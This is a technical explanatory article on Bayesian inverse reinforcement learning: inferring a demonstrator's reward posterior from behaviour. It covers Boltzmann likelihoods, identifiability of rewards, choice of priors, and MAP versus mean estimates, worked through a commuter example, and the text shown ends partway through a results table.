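# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and posterior inference over rewards

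## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The method represents the agent's goals as an unknown reward function, which assigns a number to every situation. It starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it using the agent's actions. The result is a distribution called the reward posterior, whereas other methods produce a single best guess.

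### From a reward to behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world that moves in steps. At each step the world is in one of a set of states, and the agent picks one of a set of actions. The transition probability T(s,a,s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of earlier history. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. The last component is the reward function R, which in the simplest version depends only on the state.

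A commuter at a bus stop has three possible states: at the stop, on the road on foot, or at work. At the stop she can wait or walk. If she waits, the bus comes with probability 0.5 and takes her to work by the next step; otherwise she is still at the stop. If she walks, she spends one step on the road and then arrives at work. Each step at the stop has a reward of −1, a step on the road −2, and arrival 10, after which the process ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

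A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The return is the sum of all rewards along the way, each multiplied by γ once for every step that passes before it. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, in which the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state:

Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q*(s′,a′)

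For the commuter, being on the road is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so walking from the stop is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. The value v of waiting until the bus comes satisfies v = −1 + 0.9(0.5 × 10 + 0.5v), which gives about 6.4. This is more than 5.3, so she should wait.

Forward planning means computing the optimal Q-values or policy for a given reward function. A problem with three states can be solved by hand, but larger problems need an algorithm such as policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, switches to a better action in every state where one exists, and repeats until no state has a better action.

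If the bus company cuts the service so that the bus comes with probability 0.25 per step, the value of waiting for it drops to about 3.8, while walking still yields 5.3. The commuter's tastes haven't changed, so she should now walk, but someone who had copied her old habit would keep waiting. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason for learning a reward and not only a policy, because the reward can be used to compute a new policy when the environment changes.

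### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from observed behaviour and known transition probabilities. Rudolf Kalman formulated essentially the same problem in control theory in 1964, calling it inverse optimal control. The machine-learning version dates from 1998, when Stuart Russell asked which reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time and its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

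Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward. Suppose an observer knows that the bus has a half chance of coming and knows two of the commuter's three rewards, but not the road reward, which reflects how she feels about walking. The observer sees her wait every morning. Waiting is optimal for any road reward below about −0.82, so a commuter with a road reward of −2, who would rather not walk, behaves exactly like one with a road reward of −20, who dreads it.

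Ramachandran and Amir use an example with four states, s0 to s3, and two actions to argue for a probability distribution over rewards. The optimal policy takes action a1 in every state. From s1, that action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each; all other moves are deterministic. Under this policy the agent tends to return to s1. At least three kinds of reward function could reasonably explain the policy, because the high reward could be at s1, s2 or s3. An agent that wants to reach s2 or s3 also has a reason to return to s1 and try a1 again.

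There are sillier candidates too. As Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so zero always fits. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a policy that always takes action a1, a reward vector R belongs to the set if, for every other action a,

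(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P₁ and Pₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities under a1 and a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that always takes a1. The condition requires a1 to lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. It is linear in R, so doubling a solution or adding two solutions gives another solution.

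Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that pushes the reward in most states towards zero. Other methods resolve the ambiguity using maximum entropy. Any such rule yields a definite answer, but the observed behaviour doesn't support that answer over the other rewards in the set.

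More of the same data does not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. One example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a whole trajectory the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. The extra term therefore doesn't change the agent's choices, so no number of demonstrations can reveal whether it is there.

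Imperfect demonstrators are more informative than perfect ones. A commuter at −2 who sometimes errs will walk on some mornings, because the mistake loses her little reward, while a commuter at −20 will almost never walk. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, the behaviour of a demonstrator who errs less often when an error loses more reward is consistent with a smaller set of rewards than the behaviour of one who never errs. In both cases, the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Demonstrations in a second environment can narrow the set further. After the service cut, for example, the commuter at −2 walks and the one at −20 still waits.

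### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Instead of breaking the tie, one can keep all the candidate rewards and weigh them by probability. Chajewska and Koller (2000) proposed this for decision theory, which traditionally ignores uncertainty about a user's utilities (the numbers that represent her preferences). They argued that treating the utilities as random variables lets one use experience with earlier users, or compute whether another question to the user is worth asking. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) likewise treated the reward function as a random variable.

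The tool is Bayes' rule. Suppose that only two kinds of commuter exist, one who dislikes the walk (road reward −2) and one who enjoys it (+1), and that the observer considers them equally likely at the outset. These starting probabilities, 50% each, are the prior. The observer also needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action under each candidate. Let the first commuter wait on 74% of mornings and the second on 29%. (Both figures follow from the Boltzmann demonstrator, the standard model of fallible choice, with its rationality coefficient β set to 1.)

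On the first morning she waits. Multiply each prior probability by its likelihood: 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 for dislike, 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for enjoyment. Divide each by their sum, and the probabilities become 72% and 28%. This is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next morning. A second morning of waiting raises the probability of dislike to 87% and a third to 94%. Had she walked on the third morning, it would have fallen back to 70%. In symbols, with D for the demonstrations,

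p(R|D) = p(D|R) p(R) / p(D)

where p(D) is the sum over all candidates that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Multiplying the likelihoods of the mornings together assumes that the mornings are independent once the reward is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by supposing that the demonstrator pursues her reward with a policy that does not change over time. A commuter who walks today because yesterday's wait bored her would break the assumption. The likelihood also depends on the optimal Q-values, so each candidate reward needs its own round of forward planning. This is easy with two candidates, but realistic problems may need thousands of rounds, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024).

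### Credible intervals and calibration

Rewards usually vary continuously, and a posterior over them can be summarized by a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Suppose the road reward can be anything between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely beforehand, and the commuter waits three mornings in a row. With the same demonstrator model, the 90% credible interval (leaving 5% on each side) runs from about −4.9 to −0.8.

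The upper end of that interval reflects the evidence, since three mornings of waiting make it improbable that she enjoys walking. The lower end comes almost entirely from the prior, because waiting is about as likely at −5 as at −50. If the prior is widened to run from −50 to 50, the same three mornings give an interval from about −48 to −4.7. Readers can therefore mistake a credible interval for a measurement when much of it depends on the choice of prior.

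Calibration tests whether a method's stated probabilities can be trusted. A method is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value in 90% of cases, and likewise for every other level. The share of cases in which the intervals actually contain the true value is called their coverage. If commuters' road rewards are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the commuters choose as the model assumes, then it is a theorem that exactly computed 90% intervals will contain the true reward for 90% of them. In a town with longer walks, where many commuters have a reward of −20, an interval that stops at −5 misses all of those commuters, even though its stated probability is still 90%. A faulty model of the demonstrator or a poor approximation to the posterior can also make the intervals miscalibrated.

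A useful method gives intervals that are narrow as well as calibrated. An observer who ignored the commuters and reported "−4.5 to 4.5" for everyone in the first town would be right 90% of the time, but the intervals would be uninformative.

### Learning the reward and learning what to do

Inverse reinforcement learning has two aims, which require different amounts of knowledge. In reward learning, the aim is to learn the reward itself, and success means a posterior concentrated near the truth. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies of what motivates mice in a maze and what drivers prefer. Apprenticeship learning uses the reward only to find an apprentice policy, which the learner itself will follow. It succeeds if that policy has low regret, which is the return lost by following it instead of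 the optimal policy for the true reward.

Suppose a travel app has to choose for the commuter. After three mornings of waiting, and with the prior from −5 to 5, the probability that waiting is right for her is about 95%. The app does not need to know whether her road reward is −2 or −4, though a psychologist would. Bajgar and colleagues make the same point about gathering data. Once the better of two actions in a state is known, an apprentice may need no more data there, while someone studying the reward still has reason to ask for more. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm's policy performs close to the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's unknown reward, even when the algorithm never recovers that reward.

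Ambiguity is therefore harmless as long as every reward that is still plausible recommends the same policy. That condition can fail when the environment changes. With the reduced bus service, walking is better for any road reward above about −3.6, a value well inside the 90% interval. If the true road reward is −2, an app that still tells her to wait has a regret of about 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for rewards that depend on the next state as well as the present one. A learned reward of this kind can fit the original environment perfectly and still take any values, on average, for actions whose consequences differ in the new one. The proof relies on the reward's dependence on the next state, so it does not apply to rewards defined on states alone, but it is a good reason to distrust a single reward learned in only one environment.

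The reduced service also shows an advantage of a distribution over a point estimate, which does not represent uncertainty. Given the three mornings, the most probable road reward is −5, at the edge of the prior, and an app that relied on that value alone would wait. Under the full posterior, however, there is about a 54% chance that walking is better. An app that used the posterior could take the risk into account or ask her.

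The Bayesian approach has some experimental support even when the learner finally reduces the posterior to one estimate. Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on simulated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. Their method came closer to the true rewards and produced policies that lost less return. However, the demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. This put Ng and Russell's algorithm at a disadvantage because it was built for optimal behaviour, so the results are evidence for tolerating demonstrators' mistakes at least as much as for keeping a whole distribution.

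Methods that produce point estimates have been used in practice much more than Bayesian methods. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) list applications of non-Bayesian methods in robotics, global-scale Google Maps navigation, and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic. Most Bayesian methods before theirs could handle only finite sets of states and actions, or continuous spaces of a few dimensions. One scaled further but lost much of the information about uncertainty that a posterior is meant to provide.

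## How a reward function predicts the demonstrator's actions

The 74% and 29% chances that the two commuters wait came from the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)). Ramachandran and Amir brought this model into Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, and Bajgar and colleagues still used it in 2026.

### The Boltzmann likelihood

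Ramachandran and Amir reasoned that a demonstrator who wants the highest return looks for the action with the highest optimal Q-value. The higher an action's Q-value, the more likely she should be to choose it, especially if she is good at choosing. Ramachandran and Amir picked the exponential from the many functions with this property because it met their assumptions and was easy to reason with, not because of evidence that people err in this way.

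Dividing each exponential by the sum over all available actions a′ makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is known as a softmax:

P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

The action probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values, because the odds of one action against another are exp(β × the difference). For the commuter who dislikes the walk, the Q-value of waiting is about 1.06 higher than that of walking. With β = 1 the odds are 2.9 to 1, so she waits on 74% of mornings. She waits on 89% with β = 2 and on 50% with β = 0.

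A demonstration is a series of states and actions. Its full probability is the chance of the starting state, multiplied by the probability of every action and of every transition that follows. But the starting state and the transitions contribute the same factors under every candidate reward, so they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel. Suppose the commuter waits and the bus comes, which had a probability of 0.5. The two products become 0.5 × 0.74 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.29 × 0.5, and the posterior is still 72% to 28%. Her decision to wait is evidence about her tastes, but the bus's arrival isn't. What remains is a product over the observed state-action pairs:

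p(D|R) ∝ Π exp(βQ*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ exp(βQ*(sᵢ,a′))

This formula assumes, among other things, that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change over time. The same assumption justified multiplying the probabilities for each morning together. She may have learned the policy by trial and error, but she must have stopped experimenting. A newcomer who walks once to see how long it takes would look like someone who enjoys walking.

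Her choices on different mornings are independent given her Q-values, but not to an observer who doesn't know them. In the two-commuter example, the observer expects her to wait with probability 52% before the first morning and 62% after seeing her wait once.

The transition probabilities cancel as separate factors, but they still matter because Q* depends on them. Both the observer and the demonstrator have to know them. If the commuter wrongly believes the bus seldom comes, she will walk, and the observer will infer that she likes walking. If the observer has to infer the transition probabilities together with the reward, the observed transitions are evidence about those probabilities, and their factors no longer cancel.

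The formula also needs a value for β. Ramachandran and Amir noted in a footnote that the probabilities should strictly be conditional on β, but they treated it as a fixed parameter for simplicity.

### Three left turns

The formula is simplest when a choice doesn't affect later rewards. For example, a demonstrator turns left or right and collects a reward. The reward for left minus the reward for right is −1, 0 or 1, and the observer at first considers the three values equally likely. In this example, β = 2 and the demonstrator turns left three times.

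| Left minus right | Probability of one left | Probability of three lefts | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.844 |

The observer is now fairly sure that the demonstrator prefers left, but a demonstrator with no preference would turn left three times in a row with probability 1/8. If the demonstrator turns right the fourth time, the probability that she prefers left falls from 84% to 56%. An observer who assumed a perfect demonstrator would have to conclude after that one turn that she has no preference.

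### The missing sum

In the 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir instead write the likelihood of a whole series of actions as exp(β ΣQ*(sᵢ,aᵢ))/Z and call Z a normalizing constant. They then merge Z with p(D) and point out that constants drop out because their sampling algorithm compares the posterior at two points. This is correct for p(D), which is the same for every reward. But the sum over actions that normalizes the likelihood depends on the Q-values of the reward being considered, so it changes from one reward to the next and doesn't drop out.

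Without the sum, a reward scores well if it makes the chosen action valuable, even when it makes the rejected action more valuable. Waiting has a Q-value of 6.4 if the commuter dislikes the walk and 7.1 if she enjoys it, because a commuter who enjoys walking has a pleasant alternative if the bus doesn't come. With a constant Z, one morning of waiting would raise the probability that she enjoys walking from 50% to 68%, whereas the softmax lowers it to 28%.

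In the left-right example, a constant Z also makes the posterior depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If right always has a reward of 0 and left has −1, 0 or 1, the probability that left is better is 0.998 after the demonstrator chooses left three times. If left always has a reward of 0 and right has 1, 0 or −1, the differences between the rewards are the same, but the posterior stays at one third for each possibility. With the softmax, the probability that left is better is 0.844 in both cases.

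Later papers use the full softmax, including *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar and colleagues). Zheng and colleagues even attribute it to the 2007 paper. It is unclear from the published formula whether the code for the 2007 experiments also left out the sum, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should include it.

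### Other models of the demonstrator

A Boltzmann demonstrator is slightly inconsistent. She makes mistakes today, yet Q* values each action as though she will make none from tomorrow on. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes her own future randomness into account. She maximizes her return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random her choices are, with weight 1/β. Her choices also follow a softmax, but over soft Q-values, which replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version:

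Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s′,a′))]

Here E is the average over next states s′, and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. With β = 1, the commuter who dislikes walking now waits on 78% of mornings instead of 74%, and the one who enjoys walking waits on 33% instead of 29%. Both wait more because waiting often leads to another choice at the stop, and the bonus makes that choice worth more. An observer who saw the commuter wait one morning would then infer a 70% probability that she dislikes walking, against 72% under the Boltzmann model, so the choice of model makes little difference here. The two models are identical in the left-right example because it has no later choices.

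*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of single actions. A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. If every action has only one possible result, a maximum entropy demonstrator behaves exactly this way. When results are random, a common version of the formula multiplies the exponential by the transition probabilities. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur et al., 2021) calls it a misconception that this version always describes a maximum entropy demonstrator.

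Their counterexample is a world in which the next state is completely random whatever the demonstrator does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The demonstrator therefore chooses actions at random and visits all states equally often. The formula nevertheless assigns far more probability to trajectories that pass through the high-reward state, as if she could steer towards it.

The same thing happens at the bus stop. When the commuter with a road reward of −2 starts by waiting, the formula with β = 1 gives a probability of about 90% that the bus comes at once, but the true probability is 50%. An observer who used this formula would treat the bus's punctuality as evidence about the commuter's tastes. The softmax over single actions avoids this mistake because the transition probabilities cancel.

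Both alternatives still assume that mistakes that lose a lot of return are rare. With β = 2, the odds against a mistake that loses 10 units of return are nearly 500 million to one. A single such action in the data therefore pushes the posterior towards rewards under which it wasn't a mistake. Zheng and colleagues had taxi drivers in mind, most of whom know the roads and take efficient routes, while a few are new to the job and a few make detours on purpose to charge more.

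The sparse-noise model gives each observed action its own reliability, between 0 and 1, instead of using one β for all actions. The reliability is exp(−g²), where g has a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak makes most actions almost fully reliable, and the tails allow a few to provide almost no evidence about the reward. A normal prior has thinner tails, so it would overestimate the reliability of bad actions and let them distort the inferred reward.

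The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating how reliable each action is, given those rewards. If it set the reliability of the fourth, rightward turn in the left-right example to zero, that turn would have a probability of one half under every candidate, and the 84% would not change. Zheng and colleagues report that the algorithm learns significantly more accurately than earlier methods on synthetic data and real vehicle routes with noticeable noise. However, it infers a distribution only over the reliabilities and treats the reward as a parameter to estimate, so it does not produce a posterior over rewards.

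### What no amount of data settles

Suppose the observer watches for so long that she knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, including how often he makes each mistake. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

Q*(s,a) = (1/β) log P(a|s) + c(s)

where c(s) can be any number, because a constant added to all the Q-values in a state leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged. The policy therefore fixes Q* up to one constant per state. To turn Q-values into rewards, one can rearrange the Bellman equation into the inverse Bellman equation:

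R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max Q*(s′,a′)]

This calculation needs no forward planning, which makes it attractive for sampling. Every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so each choice of the constants c(s) gives a different reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns for the maximum entropy version. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both, so the n free numbers can be the state values.

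The bus stop is an example, if the reward there can depend on what the commuter does. In the original problem she receives −1 for setting off on foot and −2 on the road. If these become −5.5 and 3, walking is still worth 5.3, because −5.5 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 10) = 5.3. A commuter who mildly dislikes both parts of the walk therefore behaves the same as one who hates setting off but enjoys the road. Changing c(s) is the same as potential shaping, and here it moves reward from one step of the walk to the next.

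Now roadworks slow the walkers down, so that a step on the road gets a commuter to work with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves her on the road. For the first commuter, the value of walking drops to −0.3, so she should wait. For the second, it rises to 9.0 because she gets to spend longer on the road, so she should walk. The two rewards now lead to opposite predictions, though no number of ordinary mornings could have told them apart. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting the demonstrator's actual reward rather than just one that fits the observed behaviour.

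Observing the commuter on a single morning of roadworks would also provide evidence about her reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, determines the reward up to a constant. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also help. Waiting and setting off must then have the same reward at the stop, which rules out the swap from −1 to −5.5. But this restriction is an assumption about the commuter that her behaviour in the original environment cannot confirm.

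Kim and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for deterministic environments in which a maximum entropy demonstrator acts for a fixed and known number of steps. From her behaviour starting in a given state, an observer can infer the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a constant. If the trajectories are varied enough, the observer can work out the reward of each step from these totals, again up to a constant. The known deadline makes this possible because shaping terms no longer cancel at the end of a trajectory, so they change which final states are attractive.

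If the reward can also depend on the next state, more reward functions predict the same actions. Suppose the bus comes half the time. The commuter could receive −1 for every step of waiting, or 9 when the bus comes and −11 when it doesn't. Both average −1, so she makes the same choices. If the bus came only a quarter of the time, the averages would be −1 and −6, and the two rewards could lead to different choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of redistribution and potential shaping, alone or combined, are the only changes to a reward that preserve a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy. They prove the same for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator.

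Their theorem assumes that β is known. If β is unknown too, the behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward. Only the product βQ* enters the likelihood, so doubling every reward, which doubles every Q-value, has no effect if β is halved. In the left-right example, a difference of 1 with β = 2 gives the same 88% of left turns as a difference of 2 with β = 1. Fixing β therefore sets the unit in which reward is measured. Judging which of two commuters dislikes walking more requires an assumption about how reliably each of them chooses, because a strong preference with unreliable choices can produce the same behaviour as a weak preference with reliable ones.

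Even the ratios between Q-value differences depend on the exponential form of the model. If the demonstrator turns the wrong way 12% of the time because her mind wanders, whatever the stakes, the frequency of her mistakes contains no information about how much she prefers left. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that the size of a preference can be inferred from noisy comparisons between trajectories under Boltzmann noise, but not under many other kinds of noise.

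Two rewards that produce the same policy have the same likelihood for any set of demonstrations, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. If an observer starts out believing that the commuter with rewards of −1 and −2 is three times as probable as the one with rewards of −5.5 and 3, the observer will still believe this after watching a thousand ordinary mornings.

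## Priors over rewards and what they contribute

The observer still favours one commuter over the other by three to one after a thousand mornings, and that ratio comes entirely from the prior. Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors, each encoding a different belief about how rewards are distributed across states.

### Independent rewards

Most of the priors in Ramachandran and Amir's "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treat each state's reward as an independent draw from the same distribution. The paper justifies this by the principle of maximum entropy, under which an observer assumes no structure beyond what she knows.

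| Prior | Density of a state's reward r, up to a constant | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 between −Rmax and Rmax, 0 elsewhere | Only the range is certain |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most rewards are small and very large ones are extremely rare |
| Laplace | exp(−∣r∣/b) | Most rewards are close to zero, but a few may be large |
| Beta-shaped | 1/√(r(Rmax − r)) between 0 and Rmax | Rewards gather at the two ends of the range |

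Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards. The two priors differ mainly in how much density they assign to large rewards. With a Gaussian standard deviation of σ = 2 and a Laplace scale of b = 1.5, the density at a reward of 8 is about 3,000 times lower than at zero under the Gaussian prior, but only about 200 times lower under the Laplace prior.

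With little data, the prior strongly affects the inferred reward. After three mornings of waiting, the most probable road reward is −5 under the uniform prior from −5 to 5, −2.3 under the Gaussian, and −2.1 under the Laplace.

The beta-shaped prior is meant for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. The formula in the 2007 paper doesn't quite match this belief because it is symmetric, with about 20% of states in the top tenth of the reward range and 20% in the bottom tenth. A beta distribution with unequal exponents would make goals rare.

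A uniform prior is not fully neutral, because someone has to choose its bounds. Ramachandran and Amir suggest that an observer who doesn't want to set bounds could try giving every reward vector the same density. This prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. It fails for a commuter who always waits, because the likelihood of waiting approaches 1 as the road reward falls towards minus infinity, so the posterior has an infinite total too. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the general reason: the set of rewards that fit a known policy is unbounded.

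They also prove that a uniform prior over bounded rewards can favour some policies over others. If road rewards are uniformly distributed from −5 to 5, waiting has only a 42% prior probability of being optimal. Their alternative bounds the values and Q-value differences that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself. For a perfect demonstrator, every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability.

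That neutrality may not hold when the environment changes. A uniform prior from −5 to 3.4 makes waiting and walking equally probable under the normal bus service, but under the reduced service waiting has a probability of only 17%. Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the demonstrator.

### Rewards that resemble their neighbours

Independence is a poor assumption when similar states have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of binary facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact are neighbours, and their rewards are likely to be related. For instance, once the agent is picking up the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door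 is locked.

To express this, they borrowed the Ising model from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H moves all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to agree. If rewards can only be −1 or 1, H is 0 and J is −0.5, then two neighbouring states with no other neighbours have the same reward with 73% probability.

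Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, then inferred the rewards under Ising, Gaussian and uniform priors for problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The Ising prior gave estimates significantly closer to the true rewards. However, they chose games in which they expected neighbouring rewards to be correlated, and they reported only the error in the rewards, not the return lost by the resulting policies. The experiment is evidence that knowing how the rewards are structured helps the observer recover them.

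Other researchers have often not used the prior to add domain knowledge. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, describes the prior as the place to insert such knowledge but assumes a uniform prior.

### Features as a prior

Large problems have too many states for a separate reward in each. The usual solution is to describe each state by a short list of features φ(s) and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

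R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

The prior is then a distribution over the weights. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for example, gives each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In one gridworld (a simulated world of square cells), Bajgar and colleagues need to learn only three rewards, for mud, water and lava.

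The choice of features can restrict the reward more than the distribution over weights does. Suppose the observer describes the commuter's world with two features, "outdoors" and "at work". The stop and the road are both outdoors, so this model gives them the same reward. If the observer knows that the stop has a reward of −1, they must also assign −1 to the road. The road's true reward of −2 then has a prior probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise that probability.

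A third feature for walking would solve the problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that accuracy depends on features that cover every facet of the demonstrator's reward and distinguish the facets from one another. It adds that Neu and colleagues proved a close link between accuracy and the scaling of the features. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, a walking feature that counts steps gives the road's contribution a standard deviation of 1. If the feature counts minutes instead and each step takes ten minutes, the standard deviation becomes 10, although the observer's beliefs about walking haven't changed.

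A weighted sum also rules out rewards that depend nonlinearly on the features. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that many tasks, for example in robotics, need such rewards. Gaussian process priors are one way to allow them.

### The most probable reward

Instead of reporting the whole posterior, an observer can report the reward at which its density is highest. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate:

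R_MAP = argmax [log p(D|R) + log p(R)]

The log prior works like the penalties in non-Bayesian methods. A Laplace prior subtracts |R(s)|/b from the log posterior for every state, the same kind of penalty Ng and Russell used. Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior.

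The equivalence between Ng and Russell's algorithm and MAP estimation is stated without proof, and it needs a particular likelihood. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, describe the problem the algorithm solves. Among bounded rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal, it maximizes the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, summed over states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. For the answer to be a MAP estimate, the log-likelihood must therefore grow in proportion to the gap, and the likelihood must be zero for any reward that makes the policy suboptimal. The Boltzmann likelihood has neither property, because widening the gap hardly raises an action's probability once it is clearly the best, and mistakes always remain possible.

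In the bus stop example, with road rewards limited to between −5 and 5, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns −5 if λ is below 1 and −0.82 if λ is above 1. The value −0.82 represents the mildest dislike of walking that still makes waiting optimal. The Boltzmann likelihood with the Laplace prior gives −2.1 after three mornings.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast five earlier methods as MAP estimates. They replace the likelihood with exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations, and choose f to match each method's objective. For Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, f is the demonstrator's return minus the optimal return. For policy matching, f is the negative squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies. For maximum entropy, f is the log-probability of the trajectories.

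Of the five methods, only maximum margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The other four have uniform priors, so their preferences among rewards within the bounds come from f alone. exp(βf) is generally a score, not a probability of the demonstrations. Converting it to a probability requires dividing by a sum over all possible demonstrations. That sum can differ between rewards, so dividing by it can change which reward scores highest. Maximum entropy is an exception because its f is already a log-probability. The equivalences explain why these methods choose the rewards they do, but they don't make the scores calibrated posteriors.

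Choi and Kim search for the peak of the posterior by gradient ascent on the reward. Each step needs the optimal policy for the current reward. The algorithm stores the set of rewards for which each policy is optimal, so it can skip forward planning when a new reward falls in a stored set. This made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search can still end at a local peak that is not the highest.

### Peak or average

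The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated reward. Choi and Kim object that it averages over many rewards that fit the behaviour badly, so the optimal policy for the mean reward may differ from the demonstrator's.

Choi and Kim's example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is always optimal. The observer sees it chosen in every state and has to infer the two end rewards. Even with Gaussian priors centred on the true values of these rewards, the posterior mean led to the wrong action at the left end, while the MAP estimate led to the optimal action in every state.

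The prior partly explains this. Choi and Kim also restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. Because the Gaussians had a standard deviation of 1, this restriction moved the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, far from the true rewards of 0.1 and 1.

They also compared the two estimates in gridworlds, using ten trajectories of 50 steps each. These are the results for 576 cells and 36 feature weights:

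| Estimate | Prior | Error in the weights | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Mean | Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
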